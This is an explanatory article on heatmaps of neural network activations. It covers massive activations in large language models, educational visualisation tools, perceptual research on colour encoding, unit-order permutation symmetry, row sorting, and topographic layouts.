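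Massive activations can also cause software failures. Owen and colleagues cite an investigation of Gemma-3 in which some activations exceeded the largest number that the 16-bit format float16 can hold, about 65,500. These activations became infinities, and training then produced invalid gradients. One number per layer, the maximum activation magnitude, would be enough to detect this problem.

#### Where the spikes come from

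Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) later traced the spikes to particular layers in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, which explains much of the landscape plot's appearance. LLaMA2-7B has 64 blocks, counting each attention step and each MLP as one block. Block 4 adds the huge values to the residual stream. They change very little until block 62, which cancels them by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign. A heatmap of only the first or last layer would therefore not show them.

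They also worked out how an MLP can produce such numbers. For a token with a spike, the output in dimension k is approximately

λ_k (s · h)²

Here h is the token's normalised hidden state, s is a fixed direction, and λ_k is very large for a few dimensions. The dot product s · h measures how far h points along s. The formula squares this dot product, so doubling it quadruples the output.

The direction s is nearly the same for all the spiking dimensions, so they spike together and the ratio between them hardly changes. The 2024 figures for LLaMA2-7B fit this well. The four largest magnitudes reported were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. If the first two belong to one token and the last two to another, the ratio is about 1.7 for both tokens.

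Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that a single dimension of the MLP's input, at a fixed position in each model, controls whether the spikes appear. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise traces the spikes to one layer, which it calls the ME Layer. The spikes may not originate in a single layer in every model, because Owen and colleagues note earlier findings that the values build up gradually in models such as Phi-2 and OPT.

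The spikes change what later layers receive, because a transformer of this kind rescales each token's vector to a standard length before every block. If two entries are in the thousands, the rescaling shrinks all the others to almost nothing, so the vector is nearly the same whatever the token was. Attention heads then tend to put much of their weight on these tokens, which are called attention sinks.

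Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) argue that spikes and sinks occur together largely because of where transformers do this rescaling. With other designs, they could suppress either one without making the language model worse. This is consistent with the collapse of LLaMA2-7B, because a model that develops massive activations during training can depend on them, even if a model trained differently would not need them.

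The location of outliers in a heatmap also depends on which vector one plots. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, separates massive activations, which persist in the residual stream across many layers, from large values inside the MLP that occur only in a few early and late layers. A heatmap of the residual stream can thus look quite different from one of MLP neurons. The pattern also varies with architecture. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) looks at models that replace some ordinary attention layers with a kind that needs less computation, and describes spikes before the attention layers with plateaus between them.

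### Teaching with small networks

Karpathy uses his black-and-white grid for teaching as well as testing. Before showing it, he derives the slope of tanh and explains why a slope of zero stops learning. The white squares show students how often this happens in a network they have just built. Students can change one number, run the code again and watch the white disappear. The notebook that follows the lecture does this, and adds a title and axis labels so that the picture makes sense without the commentary.

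Several interactive teaching tools are built around coloured activations. The best known is TensorFlow Playground, a web page where users train a small network to separate orange dots from blue dots on a plane. It shows each hidden unit as a small square heatmap. Unusually, the axes are the two input coordinates, so the colour at each point is the unit's activation for a dot at that position. A first-layer unit that uses only the raw coordinates has a straight boundary between orange and blue. Units in later layers combine these boundaries into curves and enclosed regions.

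This works because an input of two numbers fits on a flat picture. The user sees how a unit responds to every point in the square and doesn't have to guess from a few examples. No such picture exists for a unit whose input is text. The Playground also limits the network to six hidden layers of eight units, so the screen never shows more than 48 hidden-unit heatmaps.

Other tools colour different things:

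- wevi shows a tiny version of word2vec, a network that learns a vector for each word. It colours the units red or blue by their activation for the word that the user selects.
- CNN Explainer shows the channels of a small image classifier as heatmaps. Users can click on one to see the arithmetic behind a single square.
- exploRNN trains a small LSTM on simple sequences and lets users follow the data through the gates of a cell.
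- Transformer Explainer runs a small version of GPT-2 on a sentence that the user types. Its main coloured grids are attention maps, not activation heatmaps.

All of them avoid the problem of size by using a small network or showing a small part of a larger one. They do this partly to save screen space and partly because a learner has to connect a colour to a number and the number to a calculation. With five units, a learner can do the weighted sum by hand and check that the square has the right colour. The small GPT-2 has 768 numbers in each token's hidden state, and a beginner could check little in a strip of 768 coloured squares.

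There is more evidence that people like these tools than that they improve learning. In a study by its developers, 16 students were observed using CNN Explainer and then gave ratings and comments. They found it enjoyable and easy to use, and said that it helped. The study had no comparison group, so it could not show that they learned more than they would have from a textbook.

The exploRNN developers did make that comparison, with 37 participants split between a group that used the tool and a group that studied a conventional text. The text group did better on superficial knowledge, while the exploRNN group did better on questions that needed deeper understanding and found learning easier. The study was small and its results mixed, but the pattern is plausible because a text teaches terms like "forget gate" efficiently, while watching values pass through the gate may be a better way to learn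 what it does.

People may not explore such a tool much without guidance. Strobelt and colleagues logged about 19,500 page views on the public LSTMVis website over 300 days. Only about 10% of users tried the online demo, and most of those stayed with the datasets from the introductory video. LSTMVis is meant for specialists, so students with an assignment might behave differently.

Neither of the two learner studies isolates the effect of colour. exploRNN differs from a text in its animation, interactive controls and diagrams. Testing whether heatmaps help would require giving two groups the same tool, with coloured squares for one and printed numbers or bars for the other.

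## Why does the picture become harder to read as the state grows?

A state heatmap divides a fixed amount of screen space among its units, so each extra unit leaves less room for the rest. This is the main objection Strobelt and colleagues raise to using heatmaps in an interactive tool. They also consider colour hue an ineffective way to show activations, which are the most important information in the picture. Their third objection is that a heatmap makes neighbouring rows look related, although the network doesn't use the row order.

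The arbitrary order of the units would mislead readers even in a layer of ten, but the lack of space and the imprecision of colour get worse as the layer grows. These two problems also compound each other, because once there are more units than pixels, the software has to show several activations as one colour.

### More units than pixels

This table assumes a screen 1,080 pixels high, with the whole height available for the heatmap:

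| Units | Where a layer of this size occurs | Height of one row in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | Smallest LSTM of Karpathy and colleagues | 16.9 |
| 512 | Largest LSTM of Karpathy and colleagues | 2.1 |
| 650 | News-text LSTM of Strobelt and colleagues | 1.7 |
| 4,096 | LLaMA2-7B | 0.26 |

A row 17 pixels high is easy to follow across the screen and leaves room for a label. At 650 units there is no room for labels. If the software draws rows in whole pixels, 430 units get two pixels each and the other 220 get one, so some units are twice as prominent as others for no reason. At 4,096 units, nearly four have to share each row of pixels. A 4K screen, which is 2,160 pixels high, still has about two units per row of pixels.

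Showing every layer instead of one multiplies the number of values. LLaMA2-7B has 32 layers of 4,096 dimensions each, so a text of 1,000 tokens produces about 131 million values. A 1,920 × 1,080 screen has about 2.1 million pixels, or one for every 63 values.

Screen width is also a limit if the reader wants to see the words. At 50 pixels per word, 38 words fit across the same screen. LSTMVis gives every word the same width, squashes those that are too long, and has buttons to make the columns wider or narrower.

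Drawing activations as lines instead of colours doesn't remove the size problem. Strobelt and colleagues acknowledge that more than 500 units are hard to analyse as a whole in their line-based display (parallel coordinates), and their network had 650.

### What happens when units share a pixel

Image software often shrinks a picture by averaging. Suppose one pixel represents four units with activations 0.9, −0.8, 0.7 and −0.8. Their average is 0, so the pixel is white. Four idle units would also produce a white pixel, so the reader cannot tell the two cases apart.

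Complete cancellation is rare, but averaging weakens the colours even without it. If n units vary independently around zero, each with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of their average is

σ / √n

For four units this is σ/2. A layer whose activations mostly lie between −0.6 and 0.6 would have pixel values mostly between −0.3 and 0.3, so strong reds and blues become pale. With 63 values per pixel, the spread falls to about σ/8.

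Stretching the colour scale afterwards makes the picture vivid again but doesn't recover the lost values. A dark red pixel then means that four unrelated units had a high total, which is rarely useful to know.

Averaging removes less contrast when the units that share a pixel behave alike. If every pair of the four has a correlation of 0.5, the spread falls only to 0.79σ, and if all four are identical it doesn't fall at all. The contrast left in the picture therefore depends partly on which units are neighbours.

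Deliberately averaging rows of a coloured table can be useful. *iHAT*, a tool for genetic data, lets users collapse a group of rows into one row showing the mean of each numerical column. Users can group rows by a known property, such as having the same symptoms, so that the mean summarises the rows with that property. Units 1 to 4 of a hidden layer have no known property in common, so their mean can't be interpreted in this way.

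Software can also shrink a picture by skipping rows. This preserves the contrast, but a screen with 1,080 rows then leaves out 74% of LLaMA2-7B's 4,096 dimensions. A unit that tracked quotation marks would have about a one-in-four chance of being shown, and it might disappear when the user resized the window.

Another option is to colour each pixel by whichever of its four activations is furthest from zero. This always preserves an isolated spike, but it makes the layer look more active than it is. For normally distributed activations, the median magnitude would rise from 0.67 to 1.41 standard deviations. None of these methods is wrong, but their pictures differ so much that a caption should identify the one the software used.

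### When a few values take up the whole colour scale

Larger models can also have a wider range of activations, as with the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B. If a scale spreads 256 colours evenly over magnitudes from 0 to 2,000, each colour covers an interval of 7.8, so every value below about 8 gets the same colour. In a layer like LLaMA2-7B's, more than 99% of the picture would be that one colour.

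The table below compares the usual remedies on an invented layer of 40,000 magnitudes, half of them below 0.2 and 99% below 1.1. The four largest include 500 and 2,000. Each entry is a colour number from 0 (white) to 255 (the darkest shade).

| Magnitude | Even scale, 0 to 2,000 | Clipped at 2 | Logarithmic, from 0.01 | By rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 25 | 62 | 128 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 140 | 98 | 253 |
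| 500 | 64 | 255 | 226 | 255 |
| 2,000 | 255 | 255 | 255 | 255 |

Clipping, a version of Key's remedy for outliers, gives every value above a limit the darkest shade. It shows ordinary activations in the most detail, with 115 shades between 0.2 and 1.1, but values of 2,000, 500 and 3 look the same.

A logarithmic scale separates all four values. Equal steps on it stand for equal ratios, which readers can easily forget, so 500 and 2,000 get similar dark shades although one is four times the other. The scale also shows ordinary values in less detail than clipping does, with only 36 shades between 0.2 and 1.1.

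The scale also needs a lowest value, because zero has no logarithm. Starting the scale at 0.0001 instead of 0.01 would raise the colour number for 0.2 from 62 to 115 and darken the whole picture. A scale that is linear near zero and logarithmic further out in both directions can keep the sign, but it leaves only half the shades for each sign, and the reader has to know where the linear part ends.

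Colouring by rank sorts the values and gives each shade an equal share of them, here about 156 squares. Outliers can't distort the colours, because 2,000 counts only as the largest value. For the same reason, the colours don't show magnitudes. The values 1.1 and 2,000 are two shades apart, and a layer whose activations all lay between 0.50 and 0.52 would look as varied as one that used the full range from −1 to 1.

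Clipping is probably the scaling that loses the least relevant detail for viewing ordinary activations, provided the caption gives the limit and the number of squares above it. A logarithmic scale is better for quickly checking whether a layer has any outliers.

### Reading a value from a colour

Even with few units and no outliers, readers of a heatmap have to judge activations by color. If one unit is at 0.4 and another is at 0.8, a line plot shows the second twice as far from zero. In a heatmap, the second is a stronger red, but it isn't obvious what a red twice as strong would look like.

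*Graphical Perception* (Cleveland and McGill, 1984), the standard reference for this objection, ranks ten ways of showing a number by how accurately people can read it. Position along a common scale came first and position on separate scales second. Length, direction and angle tied for third, followed by area, then volume and curvature. Shading and colour saturation came last.

They tested part of this ranking in two experiments. In one, people looked at bar charts with two marked bars or segments and estimated what percentage the smaller was of the larger. Their average errors were 1.4 to 2.5 times as large when they compared lengths as when they compared positions. In the other experiment, errors were about twice as large for pie chart slices as for bars.

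Neither experiment included shades or colours. Cleveland and McGill ranked them last as a hypothesis, based on their own reasoning, their trials with graphs and earlier research on perception. Later accounts often omit that this placement was a hypothesis. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026), a critique of this kind of research, describes a ranking derived from controlled experiments, "with color at the bottom". Witt and Warden (2021), in *Better sensitivity to linear and nonlinear trends with position than with color*, credit a 1985 paper by Cleveland and McGill with finding that people judge ratios least accurately from colour.

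Cleveland and McGill also left hue out of the ranking, because hues have no single obvious order from small to large. Strobelt and colleagues specifically blame hue in their objection, and they are right about a rainbow scale, where a reader has to remember whether green is more than yellow. On a blue-white-red scale, however, hue shows only the sign, which is easy to read. The depth of the colour shows the magnitude, which is still hard to read precisely.

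One reason is that a colour looks different depending on the colours around it, an effect known as simultaneous contrast. A pale red square seems paler among dark red squares and redder among blue ones. Two units with exactly the same activation can therefore appear to differ because of their neighbours in the heatmap. A legend doesn't fully solve this, because its colours are also next to other colours. Displaying the exact number when the user points at a square does, but only for one square at a time.

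Precision matters particularly in LSTMVis because users choose an activation threshold, say 0.3, and the tool selects the units that stay above it over a chosen phrase. On a line plot the threshold is a horizontal line, and users can easily see which units are above it. On a heatmap they would have to compare each cell with a particular shade of pink, which is harder. Strobelt and colleagues still used colour for information that needs less precision, such as the number of selected units that are active at each word.

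The ranking may also matter less when there are many values. It comes from comparisons of two values, and *Rethinking the Ranks of Visual Channels* (2021) reports a retest with more, using formats that included bar graphs, line graphs and heatmaps that varied in lightness. The old ranking did not hold, and factors such as the number of values affected performance about ten times as much as the format did. Performance was worse in every format with eight marks than with four. Going from eight marks to thousands of units is a big extrapolation, but the result fits the experience of Strobelt and colleagues, who switched from colour to position and still struggled above 500 units.

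### When colour beats a line

Cleveland and McGill agreed that a table is better than a graph for reading off exact numbers, which they didn't consider a graph's main purpose. They assumed that a format that makes individual judgements more accurate would also make patterns easier to see, but there is good evidence that this isn't always true.

Correll, Albers and colleagues (2012), in *Comparing Averages in Time Series Data*, showed people a year of invented daily sales and asked which month had the highest average. Some saw a line graph, while others saw a strip in which each day was a thin stripe colored on a red-blue scale. The highest single day was almost never in the right month, so looking for the peak didn't work. Each participant answered 30 questions, with up to 20 seconds to view each display.

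People did significantly better with the colours. They chose the correct month in 81.5% of trials with the ordinary strip. When the researchers randomly shuffled the coloured pixels within each month, accuracy rose to 91.4%.

The shuffling tested an explanation based on perceptual averaging, the theory that the visual system can automatically blend the colours in a region, much as squinting does. Mixing the pixels within a month puts a fair sample of its colours into every small area, so blending should become easier, and it did. The theory gives no reason to expect a similar benefit for line graphs, and shuffling the days of a line graph made no significant difference.

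Albers, Correll and Gleicher (2014), in *Task-Driven Evaluation of Aggregation in Time Series Visualization*, extended the comparison to eight designs and six questions. These are the percentages of correct answers for the plain line graph and the plain colour strip, where guessing would give about 8%:

| Which month has ... | Line graph | Colour strip |
|---|---|---|
| the highest single day | 87.5 | 59.4 |
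| the lowest single day | 78.9 | 56.6 |
| the largest range | 74.2 | 48.8 |
| the highest average | 47.7 | 60.5 |
| the most spread-out values | 48.8 | 57.8 |
| the most outliers | 36.7 | 31.3 |

The line graph is clearly better whenever the answer depends on one or two particular days, while the colour strip is better for averages. The colour strip's advantage for spread is less certain, because only eight people used each design for each question, and the difference for outliers was not statistically significant.

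Other studies suggest limits to this advantage. Witt and Warden showed 57 people 189 noisy temperature series as line graphs and as coloured stripes, and asked whether the temperature was rising or falling overall. People did better with the line graphs, especially when the trend was strongly curved, although more than half preferred the stripes. In a 1989 experiment that Witt and Warden cite, even when comparing averages, people were more accurate with dots on a scatterplot than with shades. Nobody has fully explained why that result differs from Correll and colleagues'. Colour may therefore have an advantage over line graphs but not over every display that uses position.

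The objection to using colour in a state heatmap is strong when the reader needs to know how high a unit went, exactly when it peaked, whether it crossed a threshold or whether it was drifting. The cell that fades gradually after a line break, for example, may be better shown as a line plot. The objection is weak when the reader wants to compare a unit's general activity in two paragraphs or spot the white stripe of a dead unit. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*, likewise found that a visual channel can be better for accurate estimation than for quick detection. Length was among the best for estimating a quantity but only moderately good for making a mark stand out.

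The conditions in these experiments were also more favourable to colour than those in a real heatmap. Correll and colleagues showed one series at a time, in a strip about as tall as the line graph, and they say displays of many series need separate tests. In a heatmap of a 512-unit layer, a unit's strip is two pixels tall, with other units' colours directly above and below it.

When a reader's eye blends colours along a row of a heatmap, it averages one unit's activations over a stretch of text, which is a meaningful quantity. But when the rows are very thin, the eye can't do this without also blending some colours down the columns. That averages unrelated units, which is the same problem as four units sharing a pixel.

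Someone who knows in advance that they want averages can calculate them. In Albers and colleagues' experiment, people answered the question about averages most accurately, at 85.9%, with a line graph that included bars for the monthly averages. The colour strip is more useful when the stretches of text to compare aren't known beforehand.

### Zooming and scrolling

One way to deal with the lack of space is to show only part of the layer at a time. LSTMVis already lets users zoom along the sequence, as the genomics researcher did. Zooming in on some of the units could likewise make each square large enough for people to see its colour.

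But the number of screens grows quickly. If each unit gets 10 pixels, 108 units fit on a screen 1,080 pixels high, so LLaMA2-7B's 4,096 dimensions take 38 screens from top to bottom. If each word is 50 pixels wide, a text of 1,000 tokens takes 27 screens from left to right. One layer then takes 1,026 screens, and all 32 layers take nearly 33,000.

Zooming works well for checking a unit the reader has already picked out, such as what unit 2,533 does around a full stop. It is a poor way to find units that behave alike, because two randomly chosen units have only about a 2.6% chance of being on the same screen. For the other pairs, the reader has to remember one pattern of colours while scrolling to the next. In *Rethinking the Ranks of Visual Channels*, performance was worse with eight marks than with four, which is consistent with known limits on visual memory, and here the reader has to remember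 a row of 38 coloured squares.

Placing rows side by side means the reader doesn't have to remember them, but the reader must first choose which rows to compare. An overview of the whole layer is supposed to help with that choice, and loss of contrast does the most harm here. If two active units cancel to white in the overview, the reader sees no reason to zoom in on them.

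## Does the order of the units in the picture mean anything?

The order of the units in an ordinary recurrent layer has no effect on the network's output, so anyone drawing a heatmap of the layer can rearrange the rows. Putting similar units next to each other would let readers compare them without scrolling, and an overview would lose less contrast.

### Why the order is arbitrary

A recurrent layer computes h_t = f(W h_(t−1) + V x_t), and the network gets its output from U h_t, where U is one more table of weights. To put the units in a new order, multiply the hidden state by a permutation matrix P, a table of zeros and ones with exactly one 1 in each row and column. Its transpose Pᵀ restores the old order, so PᵀP leaves every vector unchanged. Now replace the three weight tables:

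W′ = P W Pᵀ, V′ = P V, U′ = U Pᵀ

If the previous hidden state of the new network is P h_(t−1), its next one is

f(P W Pᵀ P h_(t−1) + P V x_t) = f(P (W h_(t−1) + V x_t)) = P h_t

The last step holds because f acts on each entry separately, so applying it before or after the reordering gives the same result. If the new hidden state starts as a reordered copy of the old one, as it does when both start at zero, it therefore remains one at every step. The output is U Pᵀ P h_t = U h_t, the same as before.

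Here is an invented layer of three tanh units, with an input of 1:

| Unit | Weights on units 1, 2, 3 | Input weight | Previous activation | New activation | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4, 0, 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.66 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.2, −1, 0 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.20 | 2 |

For unit 1, the weighted sum is 0.4 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.5, and tanh turns this into 0.46. The output is 0.46 − 0.66 − 0.40 = −0.60. Moving unit 3 to the top gives this:

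| Old unit | Weights on old units 3, 1, 2 | Input weight | Previous activation | New activation | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0, 0.2, −1 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.20 | 2 |
| 1 | 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.66 | −1 |

The rows have moved, and so have the three recurrent weights within each row. The output is −0.40 + 0.46 − 0.66, which is −0.60 again.

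Three units can be ordered in six ways, ten units in 3,628,800 ways, and 512 units in a number of ways that has 1,167 digits. Each order gives a different heatmap of the same computation. The order on the screen comes from the random starting weights. If the units were shuffled before training and nothing else changed, training would produce the same network, and its heatmap would have the same rows in the shuffled order.

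Only the order of the units is arbitrary. The columns of a state heatmap follow the text, and reordering the text would change the result. Likewise, *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) notes that one can reorder the neurons within a hidden layer but not the positions within a convolutional filter.

An LSTM has more to keep together, because each unit has its own row of weights for three gates and for the proposed new content. *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2024) lists what has to move:

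- the rows of the four tables of input weights and the four tables of recurrent weights
- the entries of the matching bias vectors
- the columns of the four recurrent tables
- the columns of the next layer's four input tables (after the last layer, the columns of U).

The cell state then takes the same new order as the hidden state, because the gates combine the two entry by entry.

*Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) points out that one can reorder the neurons in each MLP of a transformer independently of the other layers without changing the model's output. Each neuron's input weights (two sets if it is gated), bias and output weights have to move together. MLP neuron 1415 in one layer therefore has no special relation to MLP neuron 1415 in the next. The residual stream needs one order for the whole model, including the initial token vectors, the normalisation steps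 and the final output table, because every layer adds to the same vector. Dimension 1415 of the residual stream in LLaMA2-7B, where some of the massive activations occur, is therefore the same dimension in every layer, but it has no special relation to dimension 1416.

### Bands that mean nothing

Readers tend to see neighbouring rows of similar colour as a group, which is why Strobelt and colleagues objected to emphasising an order that the model doesn't use. In a large layer, some of these groups will occur by chance. Suppose a fifth of 512 units, in random rows, are deep red during some phrase. On average, the heatmap will have about three red bands at least three rows thick, and a reader could easily mistake one for a set of units with a shared function.

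Real groups, by contrast, are easy to miss. If ten of the 512 units track quotation marks, there is an 84% chance that no two of them are neighbours. The reader sees ten thin red lines scattered over the height of the screen and has little reason to connect them.

### Sorting the rows

Seriation means reordering the rows or columns of a table so that similar ones are close together. Biologists do this routinely with gene and protein data, and usually draw the result as a cluster heatmap, which has a tree diagram in the margin showing how the software grouped the rows. These invented activations show the steps:

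| Unit | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The first step is to compute a distance between every pair of rows. Heatmap software normally uses the straight-line (Euclidean) distance, but this example uses the sum of the absolute differences, which is easy to check by hand. Units 1 and 4 differ by 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, so their distance is 0.3.

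| | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.9 |
| Unit 2 | | 1.2 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| Unit 3 | | | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Unit 4 | | | | 2.8 |

Hierarchical clustering then starts with every row as its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. Units 1 and 4 merge first, at a distance of 0.3, and then units 2 and 5, at 0.5. For groups with several members, a common rule called complete linkage uses the distance between the two members, one from each group, that are farthest apart. Unit 3 is therefore 1.2 from the group of 2 and 5, and 2.0 from the group of 1 and 4, so it joins 2 and 5. The last merge joins the two remaining groups at 3.2.

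The tree alone doesn't fix the order, because either group can go on top at each merge. Four merges allow 2⁴ = 16 possible orders, and n rows allow 2ⁿ⁻¹ (Sakai, Winand and colleagues, 2014, *dendsort*). One of the 16 is 4, 1, 2, 5, 3, which puts units 1 and 2 side by side even though they are the least similar pair. Sakai and colleagues call it a common mistake to assume that neighbours in such a picture must be similar.

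The leaf-ordering step chooses one of these orders. One method, optimal leaf ordering, makes neighbouring rows as similar as the tree allows. Here it gives 1, 4, 3, 5, 2 (or the reverse), and the distances between neighbours add up to 3.6, compared with 9.1 in the original order. On a white-to-red scale, the sorted heatmap has red on the left in the top two rows, an even pink row in the middle, and red on the right in the bottom two.

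The same idea works for very large numbers of units. *Rastermap* (Stringer, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for recordings of tens of thousands of brain cells. The tool groups the cells into about 100 clusters, arranges the clusters along a line, and gives each cell a place on that line. The arrangement also accounts for timing, so clusters that are active one after another tend to appear in sequence. When there are more cells than pixels, the tool averages neighboring cells in the sorted order, which loses little because they behave alike.

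Stringer and colleagues also applied it to artificial networks trained to play Atari games. For Pong, the sorted heatmap showed a sequence of activity that repeated with every volley, with separate parts for the ball moving left and moving right. In a driving game, Enduro, mostly different groups of units were active by day, by night, in fog and on ice. These patterns would be very hard to see with the rows in their original order. (The colours were rescaled for each row, so they don't show which units varied most.)

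### Different texts, different orders

A sorted heatmap depends on choices that the picture doesn't show, starting with how to measure the distance between rows. Key describes the measure 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between two rows. In the five-unit example, it gives units 1 and 3 a distance of exactly zero, because unit 3 rises whenever unit 1 falls. Without the absolute value, their distance is 2, the largest possible. There is a case for putting the two units together, since units that always move in opposite directions carry the same information, but a reader looking for units that are active at the same time would want them apart.

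Even with the distance and the tree fixed, the leaf ordering can change how many groups a reader sees. Sakai and colleagues drew the same clustering of 150 iris flowers with four different leaf orderings. Three of the heatmaps suggested two groups, and the fourth, which used their own method, suggested three. The flowers come from three species, but someone exploring a hidden layer has no known labels to check the groups against.

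The order also depends on the text. If the software re-sorts the rows for every passage, row 40 is a different unit each time, and the reader can't compare two heatmaps. It is better to compute the order once, on a large and varied sample, and use it for every passage.

Keeping the order also protects against finding patterns in noise. If 512 units switched on and off at random over six characters, an average of eight would share each of the 64 possible on-off patterns, and sorting would stack them into neat blocks. Colouring a second text without sorting again tests whether a block is real, because only units that behave alike will still form one.

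The hardest limit to get around is that a list has only one dimension. Each row has at most two neighbours, but a unit can resemble many others in different ways. Stringer and colleagues showed this with simulated cells, each responding to a particular place in a square. Sorting the cells produced a line that wound through the square, so some cells that were close together in the square were far apart in the list. They had the same difficulty when they showed 5,000 photographs to AlexNet, an image classifier, because its units differed in too many ways for any single order to arrange them clearly. They recommend using the sorting tool for a first look at new data, followed by proper measurements.

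### Topographic activation maps

A unit can have more neighbours on a plane than in a list. Krug and colleagues arrange units on a plane in their topographic activation maps, first published in 2022 and modelled on the coloured head diagrams that show EEG recordings. They first choose groups of inputs, such as the ten digits of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten numerals. For each unit, they compute the average activation for each digit and subtract the average over all the digits. This gives each unit ten numbers, and units with similar numbers should go close together on the plane.

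They compared 11 ways of placing the units. Five were existing methods, including the projections PCA, t-SNE and UMAP. A sixth, particle swarm optimisation, treats the units as particles that attract and repel each other. The other five each started from one of the existing layouts and used the particle forces only to spread the units out evenly.

Krug and colleagues mainly tested the layout methods on a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units. They first inspected the maps and kept the methods whose maps were round, had no gaps and showed clear regions. They then ran each remaining method 100 times and scored the images. UMAP followed by particle swarm spacing scored best overall, although t-SNE with the same spacing did about as well on some measures. In a convolutional network, the UMAP version scored best on every measure.

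To test whether the maps could reveal mistakes in a dataset, the researchers relabelled 90% of the T-shirts as trousers in the test data of a set of clothing pictures. They then drew separate maps for the pictures in each class that the network classified correctly and incorrectly. The map for misclassified "trousers" looked very much like the map for correctly classified T-shirts, which pointed to the labelling error. In a second test, they relabelled 90% of the zeros in the MNIST training data as ones. Correctly and incorrectly classified zeros then had nearly the same map, which again pointed to the error.

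The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the maps would help someone who didn't know where the error was. Krug and colleagues also found the second pattern where the network simply had trouble telling sneakers from ankle boots. A table of labels against predictions would probably have exposed both errors with less work, because most of the misclassified "trousers" would be predicted as "T-shirt".

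A bigger weakness is that the scoring involved no readers. One set of measures tested how little an image changed after blurring or shrinking, and another measured the number and size of its red and blue regions. A smooth map with a few large regions scores well on these even if nobody can learn anything from it. The paper's abstract claims that people can interpret the maps without expertise in machine learning, but its conclusion says that getting useful insight from a map takes experience, and recommends practising on toy examples.

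The colouring is also misleading. Krug and colleagues fill the space between units by blending the colours of the nearest ones, as EEG diagrams do between electrodes. This is reasonable on a scalp because the blend estimates a real voltage, but there is no activation between two hidden units to estimate. The finished map has 10,000 pixels for 128 units, so nearly 99% of the coloured area does not represent any unit. Krug and colleagues noticed one result of this in the plain t-SNE layout, where gaps between the units enlarged the red region and made it look as if most units were highly active. Even spacing corrects the sizes, but a plot of 128 coloured dots would show the same activations without adding artificial values between them.

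White areas are also ambiguous. White means only that a unit's average activation is the same for every class, so a unit that never activates looks the same as one that is always strongly active. The clothing maps all had a white region in the upper left, and Krug and colleagues suggest that the network had spare capacity or units that never activated, but the maps alone can't confirm that those units were inactive.

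The map is also less suited to text because it uses both axes for units and leaves none for time, so following a sentence would take a separate map for every word. A sorted heatmap shows less clearly which units are alike, but it keeps the whole sequence in one picture.

### Networks trained with a layout

Researchers can also assign the units fixed positions before training, then train the network to make neighbouring units similar. Krug and Stober (2019) did this with a convolutional speech recogniser in *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition with Learned Topographic Filter Maps*. They arranged layers of 256 filters in 16 × 16 grids and layers of 2,048 filters in 64 × 32 grids, and added a term to the training objective that encouraged similar weights within each 3 × 3 neighbourhood.

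It only partly worked, because the activations still changed so abruptly across the grid that Krug and Stober had to smooth them before the maps were readable. Many regions also responded strongly to the same speech sound, so the most active region didn't show what was typical of that sound. Krug and Stober describe the effect on the recogniser's performance as negligible, but give no figures.

A later language model, TopoLM, constrains activations instead of weights. Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, placed the 784 outputs of each attention step and each MLP on a 28 × 28 grid, and added this penalty for every layer:

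½ (1 − corr(r, d))

For each pair of units, r contains the correlation between their activations and d contains one divided by their distance on the grid. The penalty is zero when closeness and correlation match perfectly, and ½ when they are unrelated. To save computation, Rathi and colleagues applied the penalty to small random patches of the grid. They also had to give each layer its own random arrangement of units, because otherwise the model lowered the penalty by passing the same pattern from layer to layer.

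Rathi and colleagues then coloured each unit by how differently it responded to verbs and nouns. They measured the clustering with Moran's I, which is 1 when neighbours match perfectly and close to 0 when the arrangement is random. TopoLM scored 0.48, and an otherwise identical model without the penalty scored 0.11. When they also smoothed the activations to imitate a brain scanner, TopoLM's score rose to 0.81 and the other model's rose to 0.60. Smoothing alone can therefore make an arbitrary layout look well organised, which is another reason to distrust blended colours.

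*Topoformer* (2025) gets a layout another way, by restricting which units can connect, so that mostly nearby ones do. *TopoNets* (Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty, 2025) blurs the grid of weights during training and rewards the network for resembling the blurred version. Surprisingly, constraining weights may also smooth activations better than constraining the activations themselves, as *Beyond topography* (2025) reports for convolutional networks.

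A statistically clear layout can still be too weak to notice in a heatmap. In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) trained image classifiers with a similar penalty and found the 16 units that responded most to each class. These units were 9.9 grid steps apart on average, compared with 10.6 in the ordinary network, the distance expected from random placement.

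The penalty affected how the network used those units. Ranka and colleagues copied the units' activations from a picture of the class into the network while it processed another picture. This changed the output 2.8 times as much as copying 16 random units did, compared with 1.7 times in the ordinary network. But single units were no more selective for particular classes than without the penalty, so a layout doesn't make an individual row easier to interpret.

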